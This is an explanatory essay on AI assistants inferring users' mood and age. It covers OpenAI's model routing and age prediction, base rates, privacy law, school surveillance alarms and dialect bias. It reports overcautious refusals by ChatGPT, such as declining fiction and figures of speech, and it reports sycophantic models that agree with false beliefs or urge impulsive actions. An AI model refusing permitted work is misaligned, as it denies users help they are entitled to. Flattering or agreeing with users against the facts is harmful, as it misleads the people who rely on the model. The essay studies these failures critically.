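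A broader description followed on 28 September, when the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company had begun testing a system that may switch models when conversations touch on "sensitive and emotional topics". Switching happens message by message and is temporary. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

The two descriptions call for different inferences, because acute distress is a state of the person and an emotional topic is a property of the text. Emotional topics are much easier to detect, but they are also far more common, and many people who write about grief or divorce are not in distress. A topic detector might flag a student with an essay on Sylvia Plath and miss a user in despair who asks only for the opening hours of a bridge.

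The Decoder reported a user's technical analysis in which harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. One user's tests can show that such switches happen, but not how often in ordinary use or how many distressed messages the router misses. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Turley's statement gives an accuracy figure.

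When a router decides on each message separately, a mistake need not affect the rest of the conversation, but there are many more chances to make one. If a router wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages and its errors were independent, someone who sent 50 ordinary messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong switch. In practice, errors would cluster on people who write emotionally, so fewer users would be affected, but each of them more often.

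Acute distress is probably rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone in acute distress, a detector that catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a precision of about 8%. Among 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 incorrectly.

It is also hard to measure how common distress is. Someone who simply counted the flags would put the rate at 1.09%, eleven times too high. The standard correction is:

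true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the right inputs, this gives 0.1%. But if the company mistakenly put its false-alarm rate at 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would drop to 0.04%. Any published figure for a rare state of mind therefore depends heavily on how accurately the company has measured its detector's false-alarm rate.

Low precision may be tolerable if the only result is a slower and more careful reply. But the same announcement also described a feature that notifies parents when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. A false alarm could frighten the family or reveal something the teenager wanted to keep private, and a missed case could lead to a death. The best threshold for notifying a parent may differ from the best one for switching models, even if both decisions use the same estimate.

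Routing would settle very little in the resignation example. A router might classify "I'm done with these people" as emotional and pass the message to a reasoning model, but that model would still have to decide whether to send the email.

### Age prediction

OpenAI's other system, which predicts users' ages, makes more use of the time of day and the account's history. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 20 January 2026) announced its rollout on consumer plans. The model uses signals such as the hours a user is active, the age of the account and the age the user has given.

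If the system classifies a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. This can happen even if the user gave an adult's date of birth when signing up. OpenAI also applies the protections when it is unsure or has incomplete information. Predictions can change, so an account may lose the adult version after having it for months. Adults can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age.

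Age is much easier to infer than mood because it hardly changes while the evidence builds up. If a teenager is only 1.1 times as likely as an adult to be active at a certain hour, activity at that hour on one evening is almost no evidence of age. Thirty such evenings, if they were independent, would give a combined ratio of about 17. Real evenings are not independent, since people have routines, but months of use can still add up to good evidence. Whether the user has thought about her resignation is specific to one night, so the assistant has only one time of day to use as evidence.

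Unlike impulsiveness, age also has a ground truth, the date of birth on a document, so OpenAI could in principle report how often its system is wrong. Its January announcement gives no error rate, and its current help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

If OpenAI relied on user corrections to find the system's errors, it would see many of the adults wrongly placed in the teenage version but almost none of the teenagers wrongly classed as adults. A misclassified adult has a reason to complain and verify their age, while a 15-year-old classed as an adult does not, and may prefer to stay that way. To measure how often the system misses teenagers, OpenAI would need to check the ages of a random sample of accounts classed as adult.

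In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a quick way to confirm their age. By autumn 2026, according to its help page, whether users could verify their age depended on their account, although adults whom an updated prediction had moved into the teenage version could do so at any time.

An assistant that held back impulsive requests would also get lopsided feedback, but in the opposite direction. The user with a signed contract would protest at once if it delayed her email, but someone whose rash resignation it sent without comment might blame herself, her manager or the time of day, and never report a mistake.

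### Recognising distress without acting on it

Correctly inferring a user's emotional state helps only if the assistant then responds sensibly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to sources of help. Better detection would not have fixed those failures, because the problem was the response.

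The success at spotting distress is compatible with models' poor scores on *AttuneBench*. Recognizing a crisis takes a less precise judgment than choosing among 20 words, and people in crisis may say so more openly. An assistant could therefore be fairly good at noticing that a user is desperate and still be poor at telling whether she is irritable or upset.

The tests of elapsed time and of shopping agents found a similar gap between what systems identified and what they acted on. For the resignation email, researchers could usefully test separately whether an assistant identifies that the email is hard to take back and whether it mentions this before sending it.

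When the inference is uncertain, the system falls back on the developer's default. Under Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, the model starts by assuming that the user is a capable adult. OpenAI's age system applies protections whenever it is unsure of a user's age. A protective default is easier to defend for age than for reflectiveness, because a document can prove a user's age and the restrictions cover a limited range of content. A user has no comparable way to show that she has thought about leaving her job, so an assistant that held back emails whenever it was unsure would delay nearly everyone who asked it to send a resignation.

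## What affect inference costs in privacy

An assistant can reduce a user's privacy by inferring her mood, even if it never acts on the result. The company may keep data that it would otherwise have deleted. The inference also creates new information about her, which she didn't disclose and which may be false. Someone may later reuse that information for advertising, insurance, employment or policing. People who know that software is assessing their mood may also stop writing freely.

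The user who asks an assistant at 1:40 a.m. to send her resignation has chosen to share eleven words with it. She might not mind if the assistant notices that they sound angry. She would probably mind if it then recorded in her profile that she makes career decisions in anger, and she would mind more if her manager could read that.

### Better accuracy usually needs more data

A system can judge the tone of one message from that message alone, but to compare a user with her own habits, it needs a long record of what she sent, when she sent it and which requests she took back. Drafts might also help, since a user who rewrites a message five times is presumably thinking about it, but a company that collected them would hold words she had decided not to send.

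Such records might have to cover several years. Suppose 30% of this user's impulsive requests contain angry wording, and the assistant is estimating that figure from her history. With *n* impulsive requests, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / *n*), so reducing it to 10 percentage points takes 21 impulsive requests. If she makes 100 important requests a year and 5% are impulsive, the assistant would need about four years of her history, including what she did after each request. Pooling her data with other people's would be quicker but would involve more people's records.

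A company that uses more personal data intrudes further on its users' privacy, but its predictions may not become much more accurate. PwC's gambling model gained little accuracy from older records, and the text that AV-Sense saved from people's screens hardly helped predict their moods.

Developers know about this conflict. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviews 62 papers on protecting privacy in systems that infer emotions. Thirteen treat privacy partly as an obstacle because it leaves developers with too little data, which one team calls the "small data problem". Several papers add that this shortage makes systems less accurate or less representative.

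Privacy protection can also limit what researchers learn. It is the reason Costa-Gomes and colleagues couldn't follow individual Copilot users from day to night.

### Creating a new fact

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which stores what a user wrote, from inference, which adds something the user didn't state. In its example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. From that request, a model can make plausible guesses about her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health.

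Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that generated such inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of them. They were mostly curious rather than upset, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Inaccurate inferences caused more of the discomfort than accurate ones, although users considered 77% of all the inferences accurate. They rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. Roughly two thirds of the inaccurate inferences therefore made people uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones. In one case, a participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another, it treated a single request as a habit.

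Users' comfort depended on surprise as well as intrusiveness. Average comfort was 1.74 for intrusive inferences that surprised users, but 3.17 for intrusive ones they had expected. One woman reacted to an inference that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't realised that anyone could work this out from her chats, though she didn't say it was wrong.

People can also be forced to reveal more about themselves to correct a wrong inference. If an assistant recorded that the resigning user acts rashly at work, she might have to describe months of private conversations with her partner to correct the record. Similarly, adults whom ChatGPT mistook for teenagers could verify their age with a selfie or an identity document.

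Technical research on privacy has mostly focused on the data that goes into systems that infer emotion. Of the 62 papers that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed, 39 described the input, such as faces or speech, as sensitive, but only six considered the nature of the resulting inference. About a third equated privacy with data security. By that standard, a phone could protect its owner's privacy by never sending anyone a picture of her face, even if it sent a company the inference that she looked angry.

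Inferences can involve people who never used the system. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) asked survey participants whether each AI inference included other people's data as well as their own. Inferences from the resignation message would often include someone else's data, because a model could infer something about the manager's conduct as well as the user's mood.

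### What ChatGPT has saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using histories that 80 people had requested under EU data protection law and then donated. They found 2,050 saved entries from 65 of the 80 people, and detected no request to save 96% of them. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

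Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. One example described a user's fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires, 16% intentions and 14% emotions, so about 7% of all entries recorded emotions.

This fits OpenAI's stated aim of saving lasting details rather than passing ones. A note that the user has wanted to leave her job since spring would help an assistant judge the resignation, but it is probably the note she would least want her employer to see.

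OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the entries contained data in the categories that EU law protects most strictly, and 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries. On a sample, its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% for the legal categories, so the 7% is less certain than the 52%.

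A language model judged that users had stated 77% of the entries, either directly or in other words, and that 9% had weak support or none. For example, a user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana." That error is harmless, but an assistant could similarly infer a lasting trait from one angry message.

### Reusing the inference

An inference that helps an assistant protect someone can also help a seller exploit them. When 5% of requests are impulsive, only 30% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example are right, too few to justify holding back an email. But a flagged request is still six times as likely as an average one to be impulsive. That is accurate enough to be useful to an advertiser, who loses almost nothing by making a tempting offer to the wrong person.

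Chatbot companies already use conversations for advertising. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced personalised ads based on the context of a conversation. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads from that December. It made exceptions for topics such as health, religion and politics, but not, for example, for a user's anger at their manager.

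People's comfort with an inference depends on who uses it and for what. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 for the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it, and 2.34 for outside services acting on it. One participant said he had accepted a loss of privacy in return for help with his emails, but he had not agreed to any such exchange with an advertiser.

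These ratings fit *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A user may willingly tell an assistant that she is miserable at work in order to get help. Passing that information to a recruiter or an insurer breaks the norm under which she shared it, even if it is accurate and nobody hacked anything.

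The privacy risks are greater when emotion inferences reach insurers or the police. In *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) warn that companies can package these inferences and sell them to insurers, often without the person's knowledge. They also describe a Facebook system that flagged users who might be at risk of suicide, after which a human reviewer decided whether to involve the police in a welfare check. Such a check could save a life, but it could also send an officer to the home of someone who only wanted to vent.

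At work, the person who learns of the inference may have power over the person it describes. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) reports that more than half of large US employers use software that tries to infer employees' internal states. If the resigning user's employer provides her assistant and can see what it saves, her manager might learn that she is thinking of leaving before she has decided to.

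### What people think of it

Surveys and interviews about emotion recognition find much more hostility than Monteiro and colleagues did. *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020) cites a UK survey in which 50.6% of people were uncomfortable with it, 30.6% would accept it if nobody could link the results to them, and only 8.2% would accept it even if someone could. Andalibi and Buss also interviewed 13 American social media users, many of whom found it invasive and scary.

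Roemmich and Andalibi also interviewed 13 American users about systems that would infer distress and offer help. Most disliked the idea, though a few were more positive when they imagined it helping someone else. Both studies recruited people who had posted about good and bad experiences in the past year, and they may have used the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

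Larger surveys have found similar results. UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States. Their comfort with affect inference was low in all 11 settings, even healthcare, where it was highest. People with disabilities were among the less comfortable groups. People of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, though not in public spaces or job interviews.

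People seem to object to emotion inference even when there is consent. For *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, and a second sample of 385 people from minority groups or with mental illness, to judge 56 scenarios. Every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality, but judgments were still generally unfavourable. In workplace scenarios, people were more positive about group-level mental health support and safety than about diagnosing individuals. The second sample was more worried about privacy overall but more positive about uses that might improve their access to care.

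Several differences may explain why the ChatGPT users were so much calmer than people in the other studies. They were judging a service they had chosen, and most used such services daily, so people who distrust AI were probably missing from the sample. Many of the inferences about them concerned interests or goals rather than feelings. They also saw the actual inferences, which some found useful, while people in the other studies had to imagine what a system might conclude. The study had only eighteen participants, too few to tell whether seeing real inferences reduces fear or whether these participants had little to begin with.

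Nazanin Andalibi co-wrote nearly all of the American studies of emotion recognition described here, and she argues publicly for regulation. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but replication by another group would strengthen them. Some independent support comes from a UK survey of 2,068 people, in which large majorities worried about emotional AI being used for manipulation (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2024).

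### Writing for the detector

People who expect software to judge their feelings also expect to change their behavior. Participants in Andalibi and Buss's study thought they would post less, post more vaguely or stop using a platform. The researchers caution that people may not do what they predict.

Workers have less freedom to leave. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) reports that the 15 American workers interviewed regarded emotion monitoring as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers argue that it can enforce *emotional labour*, the work of displaying the feelings an employer wants. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 395 American adults, found that people expected to either conform to the system or quit. Some of the harms they anticipated would remain even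 if the system read everyone's emotions correctly. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (*Interactions*, 2025) reports that workers already monitored this way feel anxious and try to make the system interpret them favourably.

If an assistant's users did the same, its accuracy would also change, and whether it rose or fell would depend on who adapted. In the earlier example, angry wording had a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the angry people acting on impulse learned to write politely to avoid being delayed, the ratio would fall to 1.5. If instead half of the angry people with considered requests did so, because they were tired of being questioned, it would rise to 6. A company might welcome the rise as an improvement in its detector, even though it happened because users censored themselves.

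The loss would be greatest for people who use an assistant because they can't talk freely elsewhere. Someone may benefit, for example, from writing a furious letter they never intend to send. None of these studies measured whether real users of a chat assistant write differently once they know it infers their mood.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act covers less emotion inference than the term *emotion recognition system* suggests. Article 3(39) defines such a system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their *biometric data*, meaning data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Act's ban on emotion recognition applies. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary,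 lists inferring emotions from written text without biometric data as outside the ban. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that keystroke patterns count as biometric data and that fatigue and pain don't count as emotions.

Applied to the resignation request, these rules give some odd results:

| What the assistant infers | From what | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| She is angry | The words of her message | No |
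| She is angry | The rhythm of her typing | Yes |
| She is angry | Her voice, if she speaks the request | Yes |
| She doesn't really intend to resign | The rhythm of her typing | Probably, as an inferred intention |
| She doesn't really intend to resign | The hour and her account history | Probably not |
| She is exhausted | The rhythm of her typing | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

Even where the definition applies, the ban covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The ban would generally stop an employer from using an assistant that inferred staff anger from the way they type, but not one that inferred it from their words.

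Outside those settings, the main duty of organisations that use emotion recognition systems is to inform the people exposed to them, with exceptions for detecting and investigating crime. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that a regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July. The amending regulation gave some providers until December to start marking AI-generated content, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists no such extension for the duty to disclose emotion recognition. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. None of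 these emotion recognition rules apply to a chat assistant that infers mood only from text.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, so it also applies to inferring a user's emotional state from conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a system the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the GDPR. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

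The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted those categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription, because someone could draw conclusions about health from them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An assistant's inference that a user is depressed would therefore probably be health data even if she isn't. An inference only that she is angry tonight would probably be ordinary personal data. She could still ask for a copy and have errors corrected, but the company would have more legal grounds for using it. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, but in July 2026 the proposal still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

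### What US law covers

In the United States, legal protection depends largely on where someone lives. Roemmich and Andalibi wrote in 2021 that federal and state medical privacy laws didn't cover emotions and conditions inferred from online activity. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) now counts health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, as consumer health data. But the act doesn't protect people acting as employees, and a passing mood may not count as health information.

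California's Consumer Privacy Act is broader in that it treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including psychological trends, behaviour and attitudes. A stored label such as "impulsive" would fit that description well. Californians can ask to see such inferences and tell a business not to sell them, but the law doesn't generally require a company to get permission before making them.

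### What the safeguards leave out

The simplest safeguard is to use an inference while replying and then discard it. This prevents a company from accumulating a record of a user's moods and makes reuse harder. But the conversation remains, and anyone who holds the text can run the inference again later with a better model. The reply may also preserve the inference, since a transcript containing "You seem upset, shall I wait until morning?" records it as clearly as a label would. An assistant that forgets everything also can't learn that a particular user swears constantly out of habit, not anger.

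Processing data on the user's own device helps protect the raw data. Many of the papers that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed used *federated learning*, in which devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. But the system still infers the user's emotion, and the device can send out that result, such as the word "angry", even if it keeps every message private. Today's large assistants also mostly run on company servers, so the user's requests leave the device anyway. If the device is a work laptop, it may also belong to the user's employer.

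People have to decide whether to opt in before they know what a system will infer. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants was taken aback by an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and hard coursework. "So I've shared this much with... OpenAI," she said. Employees may also feel unable to refuse, and a user can't consent for the manager or partner she writes about.

Showing people the inference would partly reduce their surprise. Monteiro and colleagues' tool linked each inference to the messages behind it, and one participant wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong." But correction doesn't help when an inference is accurate but unwelcome, and in those cases people preferred limits on how it was used. Displaying an inference can also upset users or reveal it to someone looking over their shoulder, and it would teach users which words to avoid.

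Dash and colleagues propose rewriting a message before the assistant receives it. Their system would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. The approach works for questions, but an assistant can't send a resignation without knowing who is resigning. Rewriting would also remove much of the evidence about whether the user had thought the decision through.

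For rare and irreversible actions, a company can avoid most of these privacy harms by asking everyone to confirm. In the earlier comparison, when a needless question was a hundredth as bad as a mistaken resignation, adding a good detector reduced total harm by the equivalent of about one mistaken resignation per 1,800 requests. To get that benefit, the company would have to analyse the mood or history of all 1,800 people.

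## What happens to people who are misread

A false alarm can lead to a slightly worse answer or to police arriving at someone's home in the middle of the night. When a system misses a real problem, the person may send a message they can't take back or remain in danger without help. The amount of harm depends heavily on what the system, or the people it alerts, can do next.

### False alarms in ChatGPT

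When OpenAI began switching emotional messages to other models in autumn 2025, many paying users objected, and they could not turn the feature off. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults "deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow". More complaints followed when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder reports that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments. Users said ChatGPT had switched models when they vented about work, expressed feelings without suicidal intent, or described fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons.

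In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, one writer said ChatGPT wouldn't discuss a scene they wanted feedback on, in which a character sees a loved one stabbed. Others described constant disclaimers, and one felt treated "like a fragile child".

These complaints show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. Even if each of the 1,200 Reddit comments came from a different misread user, they would represent only about one in 670,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The true number could be far higher, because most people would never notice a switch or post about it. The Decoder also notes that the forum attracts unusually engaged and technical users. People who got a better answer because of a switch had little reason to post about it.

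Some of the complaints may not be about errors. A switch during a rant about work was a false alarm if OpenAI meant to detect people in distress, but not if it meant to detect any emotional topic.

In 2026 adults complained that ChatGPT had placed them in its teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to "more than a few" adult subscribers, and suggests that late-night use may have contributed in some cases. People could prove their age with a selfie or document. OpenAI said it received only a yes or no from the company that checked these, but one user threatened to delete their account rather than send a selfie.

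### False alarms about suicide

Cases from American schools are better documented. Many schools use software such as Gaggle to scan what students write on school accounts and alert staff to signs of suicide or violence. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six said people reviewed the flags. Two said their staff might contact the police at their own discretion.

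*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework, which gives a rough estimate of the alerts' precision. At a school in Missouri, an administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts set off by students researching suicide for a class (Reason, 2024). Bryan and Lurye describe a case in Vancouver, Washington, where the principal called in a student because of a mildly violent scene in her short story.

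A false alarm at school usually leads to an awkward conversation with the student, but some do much more harm. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a *New York Times* report about a 17-year-old in Connecticut. Three police officers came to her home around midnight because software had flagged her as at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents woke her and brought her downstairs, and within minutes the officers learned that the flagged words came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called it "one of the worst experiences of her life".

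The same report describes a correct alarm. Software in Neosho, Missouri, flagged a message in which a girl told a friend that she planned to overdose. When police got to her home in the middle of the night, she had already overdosed. She reached hospital because someone acted on the flag. Neosho's school police make about three such visits a year, usually between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Lurye doesn't report how many of those students were in real danger, so we can't tell how many hospitalisations followed false alarms. A 13-year-old in Tennessee was more clearly misread. Friends teased her by calling her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it and police arrested her. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her from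 her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

It is hard to say whether the true alarms justify the false ones. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 American counties that used one such tool with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they averaged 26.4% lower in the counties with the tool. If the tool caused even a fraction of that difference, the lives saved would outweigh many awkward conversations. But counties that buy monitoring software may also hire more counsellors, and the paper warns against firm causal conclusions.

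Having a person check each alert would reduce false alarms but miss some students who need help. Suppose 400 of Lawrence's 1,200 alerts were serious, and a reviewer passed on 90% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest. Staff would then act on 360 serious alerts and 160 false ones, which raises precision from 33% to 69%, but they would miss 40 students who needed help. A school might reasonably accept that trade-off when the next step is sending police to a student's home, but not when it is asking a counsellor to talk to the student. In the Connecticut case, a few minutes of questions settled the matter, and a phone call might have done the same if someone had answered.

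### Misses, and messages people wished they hadn't sent

Evidence on misses is harder to find because people seldom report them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people who did. The team, made up of Anthropic researchers and two outside academics, studied 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They examined how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment*.

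A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. Where the risk was at least moderate, Claude also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret. Another step grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

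| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The last row, which covers about one conversation in 5,600, is the most relevant to the resignation. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to arguments, and some recipients blocked the sender.

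These cases resemble misses, but some people may have thought their requests through. Someone who had wanted to write to an ex for weeks might regret only that the wording didn't sound like them, or regret the message only because of the reply. The study also can't show whether a pause or a question would have changed anyone's mind.

Sharma and colleagues think the 0.018% is probably too low, since they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. But it could also be too high because of the base-rate problem. If the models wrongly found such signs in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the cases. In validation tests, over 95% of Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, which is good agreement but doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 10,000.

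The subject of a conversation was strongly linked to risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often there was a risk and the more often it led to harm. This is some reason to pay attention to a user's state, but an assistant can identify the subject of a request far more reliably than the user's mood.

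User ratings are unlikely to show when an assistant has misread someone. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. People often like an assistant that tells them they are right and writes the message for them. A company that trains its model on such ratings could end up with one that helps people act rashly. Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. CBS News quotes the company admitting that the update had been "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

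### Who gets misread more often

Emotion classifiers make some errors much more often for some groups than for others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several classifiers on African American English, a dialect with its own vocabulary and grammar, such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday", which marks a habit. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for features of the dialect, then had people label the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many dialect features, the reference labels came only from three African American annotators fluent in the dialect.

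SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made fewer such errors overall, but its false-alarm rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few, and it missed joy four times as often. Swearing seems to be part of the reason, since the labels chosen by the models and by annotators from outside the community depended more on profanity than those of the African American annotators did. Dorn and colleagues note that "You're a fool" is often friendly banter in African American communities, though white readers may take it as an insult.

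The exact rates may not apply to current assistants, because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and the models are old. The researchers also counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05. This low cut-off probably raised its false alarms for everyone. The reference labels record what readers saw in the tweets, not what the writers felt. But the labelling is unlikely to explain a gap this large, in the same direction for all four of the better models. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini that its developer trained on more diverse texts, reduced the ratio only from 2.8 to 2.6.

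Such a gap would harm users of the dialect in two ways. Suppose that in both groups 10% of considered requests and 30% of impulsive ones are really angry. Suppose also that a detector flags all of these as angry, and wrongly flags the others at SpanEmo's rates.

| | Few dialect features | Many dialect features |
|---|---|---|
| Considered requests flagged as angry | 32.5% | 64% |
| Impulsive requests flagged as angry | 47.5% | 72% |
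| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.5 | 1.1 |

An assistant that questioned everyone it flagged would question about twice as many people with considered requests in the second group as in the first. Its flags would also be less informative in the second group. If 5% of requests were impulsive, a flag there would raise the probability that a request was impulsive only to 5.6%, so the assistant would have almost no reason to question most of these users.

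The evidence on autistic people is weaker. A self-described autistic user on OpenAI's forum said that ChatGPT responded to "it's so hot I would kill for a cold drink" by refusing to help with harming people. The Decoder found neurodivergent users in the Reddit thread who reported overcautious replies to neutral statements, and one accused OpenAI of discrimination. These are individual accounts, and any user might get the same reply to the same figure of speech. *AttuneBench*'s lower scores for people with a diagnosis, some of them autistic, come from only five participants.

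A detector may misread second-language writers because people with limited English may leave out softening phrases such as "I was wondering if you could", as well as articles, whose omission lowers the analytic score. "Send resignation to manager now" could be a tired nurse's most careful English, but a detector trained mostly on native speakers might classify it as an outburst. Researchers could test this by having second-language writers, or autistic people, label their own messages and comparing the detector's false-alarm rates for them with those for other writers.

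### When a correct reading makes the answer worse

Recognising an emotion correctly doesn't guarantee a better answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to reply more warmly, then compared them with the originals on questions with verifiable answers, including medical ones. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When a sentence expressing the user's sadness was added, the increase was 11.9 points.

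The users stated their feelings outright, so the models didn't have to infer anything difficult. Warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

General damage from retraining is an unlikely explanation. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and versions trained on the same conversations in a cold style mostly kept their accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models are older, and Ibrahim and colleagues say commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that avoids the problem.

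Anger did not significantly change the effect of warmth training, so these results don't suggest that the furious user at 1:40 a.m. would get a worse answer. A sad user might be at more risk. Suppose she writes, "I feel awful. Send my resignation, I can always take it back tomorrow." Under the British rule, she can take it back only if her employer agrees. An assistant could correct her without knowing how she felt, and one that recognised her sadness could still let her make the mistake by comforting her and agreeing.

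### Doubting what people say about themselves

Some objections to acting on these inferences would remain even if the error rates fell. One is that the assistant can give its own guess more credibility than the user's word. It does this if it asks her whether she is sure about sending an email, she says yes, and it still holds the email. People do misjudge their feelings and motives, but the user knows facts about her situation that the assistant doesn't, such as whether she signed a contract last week.

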